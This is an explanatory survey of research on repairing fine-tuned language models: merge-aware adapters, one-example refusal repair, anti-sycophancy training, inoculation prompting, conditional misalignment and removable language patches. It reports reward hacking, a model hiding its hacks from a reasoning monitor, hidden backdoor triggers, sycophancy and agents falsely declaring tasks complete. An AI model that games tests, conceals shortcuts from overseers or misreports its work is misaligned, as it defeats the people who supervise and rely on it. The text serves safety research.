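Training adjusts A and B based on how a slight change in either would affect the loss, but a slight change usually has no effect after rounding. The program therefore ignores the rounding when it calculates the adjustments, a standard technique called a *straight-through estimator*.

Merge-aware training computes the loss using only the part of the update that survives rounding to BF16, so training can compensate for what rounding removes. It doesn't preserve more of the update, and rounding still removes two thirds of the norm.

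They also made the training program imitate the arithmetic of the software that would run the finished model. The repair improved the loss by only about 0.0003 per action token, and a single mismatch between the two programs could change it by more than that.

In Sandha and colleagues' first attempt on the 4-bit release, the released weights moved only about a tenth as far as intended after 80 steps. Quadrupling the learning rate for the 8-bit weights solved this. The 4-bit weights would have needed a rate more than a hundred times higher to move at all, so the team left them unchanged and trained some other weights that NVIDIA stores in BF16.

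### What the repair changed

To test the method, they trained a standard LoRA adapter on the same data in the same order, with the same loss and learning rate, and merged it after the same number of steps. The results for BF16 were:

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1, % | SWE-bench Verified, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original, NVIDIA's figures | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| Original, tested by Sandha and colleagues | 63.3 | – |
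| Standard LoRA, merged | 63.5 | 70.5 |
| Merge-aware training | 69.1 | 72.3 |

The main result is a rise from 60.7 to 69.1 on Terminal-Bench. Part of the rise comes from a change in the test, because Sandha and colleagues let the agent keep its earlier reasoning in view, while NVIDIA's standard set-up removes it. The original model scored 63.3 with its earlier reasoning kept, so the repair itself added 5.8 points, or about five more tasks out of 89. Sandha and colleagues also chose which version to release by its score on 67 of the same tasks, which slightly inflates the result.

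The repaired 4-bit model is a cleaner test because they chose it without looking at any scores. It gained 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench and between 0.7 and 3.0 on four other coding benchmarks, where the BF16 model gained 1.2 to 2.7. The repair seems to help with coding in general, though by less than the headline result suggests. The smaller gain on Terminal-Bench may also be due to the 4-bit weights that they couldn't change.

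The standard LoRA adapter changed the released weights by the same amount as the other adapter, and the same share of each change survived, yet the standard adapter did no better than the original model under the same conditions. The experiment can't show how much of this was due to rounding the weights, since the standard adapter also lacked the adjustments for the software that runs the model. In tests on a smaller model, leaving out one of those adjustments removed more than half the benefit. Sandha and colleagues don't report a benchmark score for the standard adapter before merging, so it is unclear how much improvement it lost.

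A closer look at the agents' behaviour suggests that part of the standard repair did survive. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the runs on 58 tasks that at least one of the models had failed at least once, and found these differences:

| | Original | Standard LoRA | Merge-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed, out of 89 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 61.5 |
| Tasks declared complete but failed, out of 89 | 23.7 | 25.3 | 19.8 |
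| Judged runs that repeated a failed step | 45% | 38% | 37% |
| Judged runs with no fault found | 16% | 18% | 23% |
| Reasoning tokens per call, median | 2,144 | 2,001 | 2,055 |

Both adapters reduced repetition, but only the merge-aware one reduced false claims of success. Neither made the agent check its work more thoroughly, although the stronger model ran tests before 79% of its submissions in the training data. The amount of reasoning stayed about the same, as intended. The agent's commands contradicted its stated analysis in 14% of judged runs before the repair and 13% after, so training only the actions doesn't seem to have made them less consistent with the analysis.

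To look for regressions, Sandha and colleagues tested six other abilities, including science questions, following instructions, long documents and vision. The BF16 model's largest loss was 0.4 points, on vision, and the 4-bit model's was 0.8, on following instructions. They also tested the 4-bit model on LiveBench 2.0, a broader benchmark, where it gained 10.9 points on coding and 3.8 overall but lost 3.1 on research tasks. That loss fits less well with their conclusion that general abilities were unaffected. Most of the original model's scores came from NVIDIA, and a difference in set-up accounted for 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench, so these comparisons could miss a small loss.

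### Restoring refusals with one example

None of those benchmarks measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests, a behaviour that further training can easily damage. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with none of the harmful test requests before it was trained to write database queries and with 15.4% of them afterwards, even though the training data contained nothing harmful.

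They found that a single example could repair the fine-tuned model. They began with 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and used an optimisation method to choose the most effective pair. They wanted the repaired model to behave like the original on harmful requests and like the fine-tuned version on the new task. The chosen example was a question about bypassing system security checks, answered with a two-sentence refusal. They then trained the damaged model on this example ten times.

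The table shows the percentage of harmful requests with which each model complied. The last three columns each cover one kind of damaging training and give the figures before and after the repair:

| Model | Original state | 100 harmful examples | Database queries | Hidden trigger phrase, tested with the phrase present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 → 0.0 | 18.5 → 0.0 | 92.7 → 0.0 |
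| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 → 16.4 | 34.5 → 17.0 | 82.4 → 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 → 10.0 | 27.0 → 9.7 | 92.7 → 10.6 |

The models kept what they had learned from the harmless data. After training on school arithmetic, for example, Llama's accuracy was 84.9% both before and after the repair. The repair took about a minute of computing time on Llama-2, excluding the search for the example. It also worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had begun to comply with 12.4% of requests, and brought that rate back to zero. In that case Zhang and colleagues had to use ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts.

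One example can hardly contain enough information to teach a model what is harmful, so the model probably still had the ability to refuse and the harmful training had suppressed it. The mathematical analysis in *Safety at One Shot* is consistent with this. Training on refusals changes the weights mainly along a few directions, and the most important of these are nearly opposite to those of the harmful training. A single refusal can therefore reverse most of the harmful training's effect.

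This also explains the method's main limit, that it restores earlier behaviour but does little to improve on it. Mistral complied with nearly a quarter of the harmful requests before anyone damaged it and still complied with about a sixth after most of the repairs, so a developer whose original model has a safety problem needs a different repair.

The measure of success is also one-sided, because a model that refused every request would get the best possible score of zero. The stable scores on arithmetic and database queries show that the model does not refuse everything, but few of those questions sound dangerous. A harder test would include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, just as HateCheck pairs hateful sentences with harmless contrasts.

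Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Patcher* that fine-tuning on a single reported failure often suppresses the symptom while a hidden trigger keeps working in other contexts. Zhang and colleagues neutralised hidden triggers with one example, but they had selected it for its effect on many different requests. A failure that a user happens to report may have a much narrower effect.

### Training against sycophancy

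Sycophancy is harder to correct than refusal because agreeing with the user is often right. In an early attempt, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on generated questions and answers that separated the truth of a claim from the user's opinion of it. According to *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), this significantly reduced sycophancy on held-out prompts. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes the result more narrowly, as a reduction in opinion-driven sycophancy on standard language tasks. This leaves open whether the same data would reduce flattery in a long conversation about the user's own work or relationships.

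Later methods use more realistic training data or change fewer weights. Pressure-Tune, described in *MONICA* (2025), trains models on conversations in which the user pushes back against a correct answer. Another method trains models to mention any hint in the question that might have influenced them. *A Few Bad Neurons* uses a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features, to find features connected with sycophancy. It then fine-tunes only those, so it doesn't need a large dataset.

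A model can score well on a sycophancy test by giving the same answer whatever the user says. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) rewards a model according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from survey research that favours answers more common than people predicted. In one experiment with SmolLM, a small open model, measured sycophancy on 100 true-or-false questions fell from 24% to zero when the prompt used this rule, but the model's two accuracy scores fell from 74% and 94% to 49% each. A model that answers "true" to every question would get about half of them right and show no sycophancy, so SmolLM had probably learned a degenerate solution like the one BERT learned for invariance tests. With the default prompt, the same training roughly doubled SmolLM's sycophancy, from 23% to 47%.

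Less extreme repairs can overcorrect too. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training against sycophancy can make a model worse at changing its mind when it should. A model has no reason to change a correct answer when a user only says "I'm sure you're wrong", but it should reconsider when a user points out an arithmetic mistake. Training data that contains only the first kind of user could teach the model to ignore both. Sycophancy can also be a side effect of training for other traits. The paper cites a 2026 *Nature* study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

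Researchers disagree about what causes sycophancy, which affects where to repair it. *A Few Bad Neurons* attributes it to model size and the last stage of training, in which developers reward answers that people prefer. Yang and Zehr (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this by running three sycophancy benchmarks on three open models at every major stage of their training. Sycophancy was typically well established before the last stage, by the end of pre-training and the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions. They conclude that developers who want to prevent it should start with the data for those earlier stages.

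Their evidence is more direct than an argument based on finished models, although three models may not represent the largest commercial ones, whose training is secret. The evidence also doesn't show that later repairs are useless. A developer can weaken a habit without removing its original cause, but such a repair may be easier to undo, as the damaged refusals were.

### When the repair removes only the visible sign

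According to *MONICA*, most work on sycophancy corrects the final answer and pays little attention to the reasoning behind it. But correcting the reasoning directly is risky, because a model can change what it writes about a failure while still failing in the same way.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google of *reward hacking*, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage such shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could then avoid some of the penalty by no longer mentioning the shortcuts in its reasoning.

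Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would therefore have thought that the penalty was working.

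If the number of hacks grew in line with the suspicious features, every 100 hacks at the start would have become roughly 126 by the end. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Since the model would have hacked more overall, most of the drop in suspicious language would come from it writing less about its hacks.

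Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning. In that run, the model wrote about hacking at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop writing about it in the other run. The quoted results don't show how the hacking itself changed when the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, so the 26% increase may have had another cause. The run was also small, and no production model came from it.

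The penalty on Nemotron's reasoning discouraged overall drift from the original model, whatever the reasoning was about, so it gave Nemotron no particular incentive to hide its mistakes. Google's penalty, by contrast, depended on whether the model wrote about a shortcut. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, which leaves developers to look for shortcuts in the solutions themselves.

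## Inoculation prompting

Google's accidental penalty trained a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts, but the model may have taken them more often. Inoculation prompting takes almost the opposite approach. The developer asks for the unwanted behaviour during training and drops the request once the model is in use. The model then shows the behaviour less than it would have without the request in training. Despite the similar name, the method is unrelated to inoculation by fine-tuning, a diagnostic technique from 2019.

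Inoculation prompting is meant to make flawed training data usable. A set of programming solutions may teach a model to write working Python but also to cheat by returning the one answer that the test checks for. If most of the examples teach both, removing those that cheat leaves few to learn Python from. Better data may be too expensive, and for some tasks nobody can judge the answers well enough to produce it.

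### Separating two traits

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues worked on the idea separately and published it in October 2025, in two papers that are both called *Inoculation Prompting*. The procedure is simple:

1. Identify the unwanted trait in the training examples.
2. Write a short instruction that asks for it.
3. Add the instruction to the prompts of those examples and leave the answers as they are.
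4. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
5. Use the model without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues first tried inoculation prompting on a harmless case. They rewrote solutions to school maths problems in Spanish, all in capital letters, so no training example showed one trait without the other. After fine-tuning on these, GPT-4.1 also answered unrelated questions in Spanish capitals. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt, the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

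The separation wasn't perfect. GPT-4.1 learned less thoroughly to write in capitals when the training instruction asked for Spanish. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave English answers in capitals 75% of the time when the system prompt asked it to be helpful and concise, but only 35% when the prompt left out "concise". The results were more reliable when the training instruction asked for capitals instead, with at least 96% of answers in Spanish without capitals under both system prompts.

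The instruction must be present during training, so the method can't repair a finished model. A developer who discovers an unwanted behavior afterwards must return to the version before fine-tuning and repeat the fine-tuning with the instruction added to the prompts.

### Results on flawed training data

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, each of which teaches something useful along with something unwanted:

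| Model and training data | Unwanted trait | What the instruction says | Result once the instruction is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B, Python solutions that return only the tested answer | Reward hacking | The code should pass the given test and fail on other inputs | Less hacking and more correct solutions |
| Llama 3 8B, restaurant reviews that have high ratings whenever they mention ambiance | Judging a review by its topic | Reviews about ambiance have higher ratings | The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the bias |
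| Gemma 2B, maths conversations in which the user is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | The user's solution is correct | Less agreement with most wordings, usually with slightly lower accuracy |
| Qwen 2 7B, persuasive but abusive replies from Reddit | Abuse | Write a mean and disrespectful reply | Less abuse with four of five instructions, and slightly more persuasive replies |

The Python result is the most striking. With two of the four instructions, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training, even though every solution in the training data was a cheat. It probably didn't learn much about algorithms from code that returns a fixed number. Wichers and colleagues think it learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the examples, since this version of Qwen had never learned to follow instructions.

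Two comparisons help rule out simpler explanations for why inoculation prompting works. Training with irrelevant instructions, such as "Do not write any code in C#", worked much worse, so changing the prompt between training and use wasn't enough here. Training normally and adding a warning to the prompt at use also generally worked worse.

Small changes in wording can greatly weaken the effect. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction far less effective. Training with instructions to praise the user made the model praise users less, but it still agreed with their wrong answers. The method seems to suppress mainly the behaviour that the instruction describes.

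Inoculation prompting can also make a model agree less with wrong answers without making it correct them. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) reports a new version of the maths test, built so that a model can't pass by learning a shortcut. On this version, inoculation prompting rarely led the model to reject the user's mistake and supply the right answer. Suppressing the behaviour may be enough for reward hacking, but a sycophantic model needs to correct the user instead of agreeing.

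Wichers and colleagues found few side effects when they used the instructions on clean data, which matters because developers often don't know which examples are flawed. Performance didn't drop significantly on any of the four tasks, although the model trained on clean Reddit replies became worse at following instructions in general. Two of the six models they tested also became more likely to show the unwanted behaviour on request.

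### Emergent misalignment

The main test case for the method is *emergent misalignment*, which is broad misbehaviour after narrow training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. These models went on to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?". They collect 100 answers to each and have another language model judge them.

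Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. One contained insecure code, another contained reward hacking, and the third contained only odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, so a dataset doesn't have to look harmful to have this effect. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misalignment on all three. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that a strong instruction reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three smaller models with 6.9 billion weights.

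After inoculation, GPT-4.1 still wrote insecure code, even when the instruction was removed. This is a success because the insecure code represents whatever narrow skill a developer wants the model to learn. On two tests of knowledge, the inoculated models did about as well as models fine-tuned without the instruction.

An instruction can weaken a hidden trigger that the developer hasn't found. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of secure code with 6,000 of insecure code, and put a trigger phrase in the prompts of the insecure ones. They added an instruction that the assistant is malicious only when the prompt contains "an unusual token". The trigger lost most of its effect, although the instruction didn't name it. An instruction that mentioned malice but no trigger was much less effective.

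Both papers from October 2025 tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written answers. A month later, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training strengthens the successful ones. Their models learned to cheat on programming tasks used in Anthropic's actual training and became misaligned more broadly. According to Dubiński and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced this misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude. It didn't reduce the cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the models had learned in pre-training to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, and that inoculation prompting weakened this association.

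A general instruction was enough in Anthropic's study, but Wichers and colleagues needed instructions that described the exact cheat. Alex Mallen, a co-author of the Wichers paper, points out that a developer must know how the model will cheat to write such an instruction. The method is much more practical for reinforcement learning if general instructions work reliably.

### Why asking for a trait suppresses it

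The usual explanation is that the instruction already makes the trait likely, so training changes the model's default behaviour less. Suppose a model is trained on a Spanish answer to an English question. Without an instruction, it might give the first Spanish word a probability of 0.001, for a loss (−log p) of 6.9. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompt, the probability might be 0.9 and the loss only 0.1. Training raises the model's score for the Spanish word in proportion to 1 − p, which the instruction reduces from 0.999 to 0.1. The instruction doesn't make capital letters any more likely, so the model still has to learn those.

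Wichers and colleagues turn this into a simple formula. Let d be the strength of a trait in the training answers, and e its strength when the untrained model receives the instruction. Training with the instruction then changes the model's default by

k(d − e),

where k is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. The formula assumes that training brings the model all the way to d when the instruction is present.

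For example, suppose a model's answers normally score 30 out of 100 for brevity and the training answers score 80. Ordinary training raises the default score by 50 points. If an instruction to be brief raises the untrained model's score to 75, and k is 1, inoculated training raises the default by only 5 points. If the instruction raises the score to 90, inoculated training lowers the default by 10 points, making the model more long-winded than it was before training.

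One test of the formula used GPT-4.1 mini. The model wrote answers that were both playful and brief to about 1,700 everyday requests, and was then fine-tuned on those answers in two versions. The training prompts asked for "a response" in one version and "a brief response" in the other, which was the inoculated one. When tested on prompts that didn't ask for brevity, the inoculated model was almost as playful as the other model but had picked up almost none of the brevity.

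The same experiment failed when empathy was the wanted trait and playfulness the unwanted one. The model didn't become more playful, but it didn't learn empathy either. Playful answers tend to be warm, so asking for playfulness also brings out empathy in the untrained model. By the formula, that leaves less empathy to learn. A developer can check for this before training, with little compute, by measuring how much each candidate instruction brings out both traits. The best instruction brings out a lot of the unwanted trait and little of the wanted one.

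To estimate k, they measured eight traits in each of four training runs, with and without the instruction. k was consistently close to 1, and a little lower for large changes. But the test was favourable, because the same model wrote the training answers, was trained on them and rated the results.

Another experiment by Tan and colleagues supports the idea that the model's expectations matter. They first taught Qwen to answer in German when the prompt said "You are Alice". The same prompt then worked as an inoculation against learning German from other data, but it didn't work without the first stage of training.

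A member of the team behind the second paper wrote, in a discussion of *Inoculation Prompting*, that they had originally expected the method to work by matching the instructions to the behaviour that training rewards, so that the model would stay obedient. They now think it works by making the model behave worse than the behaviour in the training data, so training does not strengthen a cheating persona. This matches the formula when e is at least as large as d.

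The evidence from other instructions is less clear. On three of the four tasks, and with another model on the programming task, instructions that brought out more of the trait before training also tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But no instruction made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat, and some still worked very well. *Inoculation Adapters* likewise reports that instructions against emergent misalignment often fail to produce it in the untrained model, perhaps because the model refuses. These cases don't refute the explanation, since an instruction can make a bad answer more likely without making it likely enough to appear, but they suggest that something else may also be contributing.

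### Traits that depend on the prompt

A model can also learn to show a trait only when a particular sentence is in the prompt. If every training example begins with the same instruction, the data contains no evidence that the learned behavior applies without it. Inoculation would then appear to work in tests that omit the instruction, regardless of the instruction's content.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) looked for this effect by repeating seven earlier experiments with irrelevant sentences in the training prompts, such as the fact that honey never spoils. In several experiments, an irrelevant sentence also suppressed the unwanted trait, and occasionally it was as effective as a real inoculation. In the Spanish experiment, however, irrelevant sentences made both traits carry over better.

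The real instructions often suppressed the wanted trait too. In one experiment, a model was trained on playful French answers to learn French but not playfulness. It learned little of either when every prompt contained the same request for playfulness. Varying the request across thousands of rephrasings restored most of the French and only a little playfulness. But rephrasing usually restored the unwanted trait too, and with insecure code it completely removed the benefit of inoculation.

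In these experiments, the formula's k was well below 1. Riché and Warncke used small models and mostly ran each experiment once, so the size of the effect is uncertain. They still think that inoculation works mainly as intended when it works well, but that some published results overstate its effect.

They also describe how inoculation prompting can appear to work when training has hardly changed the model. If an instruction asks for exactly what the training data contains, the model has almost nothing left to learn. It would still pass a test for unwanted traits, so developers also need to check that it learned the wanted skill.

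#### Conditional misalignment

Dubiński and colleagues use the term *conditional misalignment* for misbehaviour that appears only when the prompt contains cues related to the training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code while instructing it to be malicious. The resulting model behaved well without a system prompt, but misbehaved on unrelated topics under several harmless system prompts, including some that asked it to be honest. The original GPT-4.1 and a version trained on secure code didn't misbehave under the same prompts, so the insecure-code training caused the misbehaviour. Tan and colleagues had already noticed that telling an inoculated model that it writes secure code could bring back the misalignment.

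In another experiment, the training data contained 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography among 3,000 ordinary ones. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers when the question used the same format as the 90 examples. Inoculation reduced this to 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But when the inoculation prompt was present, the rate was close to 100%, and prompts with the opposite meaning could also trigger the persona. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

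This problem also occurs without inoculation. Mixing in general data protects a model's existing abilities, but Dubiński and colleagues found that it can hide emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on data that was 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when the system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format. In a separate test, they fine-tuned the model on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. This reduced the rate in the code-like format to 0.41%, a large improvement but still about ten times the rate on the standard questions.

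Anthropic saw a similar pattern when it tried ordinary safety training on its cheating models. Misalignment disappeared in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

These findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's success with inoculation. The difference may be partly because Anthropic's models learned from their own answers and reasoned before answering. Dubiński and colleagues tested both factors with models trained to give wrong answers to trivia questions. The inoculation prompt told the models to answer trivia wrongly and behave normally otherwise, so any misalignment on other questions was not something they had been told to do.

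| Model and training answers | Misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt present |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, another model's answers | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1, its own answers | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, another model's answers with the reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, the same answers with the reasoning included | 3.1% |

Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers also removed the misalignment under two similar prompts, but the benefit varied between models and was absent in Qwen3-32B. The drop from 18.4% to 6.3% is odd because neither set of training data contained reasoning. The two sets came from separate rounds of answers, and the second kept empty reasoning markers, so the format alone may have helped. The fair way to judge the effect of reasoning is to compare 6.3% with 3.1%.

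None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, so they don't show that Claude has hidden misalignment. But Anthropic measured its 75% to 90% reduction without the training instruction in the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues argue that even broad tests can miss conditional misalignment if they don't include the cues that trigger it.

#### Predicting which prompts bring a trait back

Developers can't test every possible prompt, so they need a way to choose the risky ones. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, found that similarity to the inoculation prompt in the model's internal activity is a better guide than similarity in wording.

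They fine-tuned two Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice with the instruction to be malicious. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the instruction. For each of many other system prompts, they recorded the model's *hidden state*, the list of numbers inside the model just before it begins its answer. They then used cosine similarity to measure how closely this matched the average hidden state for the inoculated training examples.

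The table shows how well each kind of similarity predicted the order of the prompts, from weakest to strongest trigger. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means one no better than chance.

| Trait and model | Hidden-state similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Emergent misalignment, Qwen 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, Qwen 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
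| Capital letters, Qwen 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The results for capital letters show why wording can mislead. "Never use capitals" is worded much like "Always use capitals" but means the opposite. A developer could use hidden states to rank thousands of prompts without generating answers, then test the most suspicious ones. This requires access to the model's internals, and the developer still has to think of the prompts. Kwon and colleagues stress that the results are correlations, so they don't prove that the similar hidden states cause the misbehaviour.

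#### Giving the trait a context of its own

Ordinary words in an inoculation prompt may overlap with words that users or developers write later. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to avoid this by inventing a token with no other meaning. A model doesn't initially know what a new token means, so they taught the meaning in *midtraining*, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. They trained the model, a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super with 120 billion weights, on 300 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave badly in a special quarantine mode and normally everywhere else.

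They then fine-tuned it on risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode. One version had been midtrained on documents covering several kinds of bad behaviour. Outside quarantine mode, it gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model without the midtraining. Its average misalignment on broader tests was 17%, compared with 41%. Using the same system prompt without the midtraining didn't help, so the documents must have mattered. The model also kept harmless features of the training answers, such as writing in German or in the style of Shakespeare.

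But ordinary inoculation prompting, with 64 paraphrases of the instruction, led to less risky advice and kept more of the harmless features, while broader misalignment was about the same. The midtraining results also didn't replicate reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. And when the new token was absent, prompts similar in meaning to those used in fine-tuning still increased misalignment, which the token was supposed to prevent.

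### Stratified inoculation prompting

Standard inoculation never shows the model how to behave without the instruction. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly et al., 2026) introduces *stratified inoculation prompting*, which adds examples of this behavior. The method needs a small set of clean examples that show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. These get varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, including some that forbid it, while all other examples get the usual inoculation prompt. In the main experiments, clean examples made up 5% of the data, and repetition raised their share of training to 25%.

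They tested this on six pairs of traits, in models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. The wanted traits included French and technical vocabulary, and the unwanted ones included sycophancy and dangerous medical advice. For all six pairs, the stratified version reduced the unwanted trait compared with standard inoculation under prompts that didn't ask for it, including types of prompt that were absent from the training. The models also kept more of the wanted trait on average, almost as much as models trained entirely on clean examples.

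In the three cases involving harmful advice, emergent misalignment was lower than with standard inoculation. It was slightly lower than in the models trained only on clean data, although that difference may be due to chance. The method didn't harm general abilities.

In experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues, flawed examples were worth keeping even when some clean ones were available. Models trained on the clean examples alone learned much less of the wanted trait. Training for longer on those few examples helped them learn more of it, but in some cases badly damaged the quality of their answers.

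Repeating the clean examples helped even when they had the same inoculation prompt as the other examples, and varying their prompts helped further. The clean examples also had to show the wanted trait. When the clean examples in the French experiment were neutral English answers, the model stopped using capitals but hardly learned to answer in French.

If flawed examples are mistaken for clean ones, the model learns the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts. Mistaking clean examples for flawed ones has little effect, so a developer should treat examples as clean only if they almost certainly are, even if that leaves few. Repeating the clean examples still helped when they made up just 1% of the data.

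Averaged over all the prompts that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, inoculated models still showed it more often than models trained only on clean data, and a direct request still brings it out. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried two ways to weaken the effect of such requests. One was to replace some of the flawed answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones. This reduced the trait roughly in proportion, so replacing half of the answers reduced it by about half.

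The other was to add a password to the inoculation prompt and train the model to show the trait only when the password is correct. The prompt brought out much less of the trait when the password was wrong or missing. A company could then delete the password from users' requests before they reach the model. This works only if the company controls every request, since anyone with the password and their own copy of the model could still bring the trait back.

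## Patches that can be added and removed

Inoculation prompting has to happen during training, and most other repairs also end up in the weights that the model uses for everything else. If one of ten such repairs causes a regression, the developer can't simply take it out. Restoring an older copy of the model removes the faulty repair, but also every repair made after it.

A removable patch adds something alongside the original weights without changing them, so deleting it restores the old behaviour exactly. The developer can also run the same inputs with and without the patch to see what it changes, or give it only to the customers who need it. An adapter kept in a separate file is removable, but it acts on every input while attached. A precise patch has to detect the inputs it applies to and change the output only for those.

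### Patches written as sentences

The simplest removable patch is a rule in ordinary code that runs before the model, such as "if a review contains '1 star', answer 'negative'". A developer can add or delete such a rule in seconds, but this one also mislabels "Will deduct 1 star for the service but otherwise everything was excellent" as negative. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022) give this example in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*. They replaced the code with an English sentence and trained a model to apply it.

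Each sentence has the form "if c, then q", where c is a condition and q is its consequence. In an *override* patch, the consequence is a label, as in "If review gives 1 or 2 stars, then label is negative". In a *feature-based* patch, the consequence is a hint that the model uses to predict the label, as in "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". The hint doesn't determine the label, because a review can praise the food and still be negative overall.

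The system has two trained parts in addition to the original model f. The *gating* part g estimates the probability that condition c is true of the input x. The *interpreter* I reads the input together with the consequence q and produces a new probability for each label. The patched prediction is

Fix = g · I + (1 − g) · f.

This is an average of the new and old predictions, weighted by how likely the patch is to apply. For an override patch, *I* gives the stated label a probability of 1.

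The table applies the "bomb" patch to a restaurant review and a police report. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Probability | "The tacos were the bomb" | "The authorities found a bomb in the restaurant" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model's "positive", f | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Condition is true, g | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| Interpreter's "positive", I | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Patched model's "positive" | 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.87 | 0.02 × 0.80 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.11 |

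The interpreter gets the police report wrong because of the hint that the food is good, but g is so low that this mistake barely affects the result. If g were 0.9, the patched model would give "positive" a probability of 0.73.

### Made-up words in the training data

The gate and the interpreter need one round of training before anyone can use a patch. Murty and colleagues started with T5-large, a language model from Google, and fine-tuned it on a task such as sentiment analysis. They then trained the gate and the interpreter on artificial restaurant sentences, each paired with patches that applied to it and patches that didn't. The gate learned to give true conditions a high probability and randomly chosen false ones a low probability. The training data also included examples of the original task, to keep the model from forgetting it. Once this training is done, a developer can write, edit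 or delete patches without training the model again.

The interpreter could do well in this training without using the patch. If a sentence calls the food "yummy" and the correct label is "positive", the model can learn that "yummy" is a positive word. Murty and colleagues therefore replaced many of the adjectives with made-up words such as "wug" and "zubin", whose meanings changed from one example to the next. "The food at the restaurant was wug" might be positive in one example and negative in another, so the model needs the patch to determine the label.

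The opposite shortcut is to ignore the sentence and answer "positive" whenever the hint contains "good". To prevent this, they arranged the examples so that the hint alone didn't predict the label. On test cases that the model could answer only by using the hint, the made-up words raised accuracy from 55.6% to 70.6%.

### Results on real text

Murty and colleagues wrote their patches after reading 10 to 20 of the model's errors on each kind of text. Yelp-Colloquial has 1,784 Yelp reviews containing slang such as "bomb" and "dope". Its control set has 67 sentences that use the same words in their usual sense, such as "The manager was a dope". In Spouse-FewRel, the model must decide whether two people named in a text are married to each other.

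| Test set | Original model | Rules in code | Language patches |
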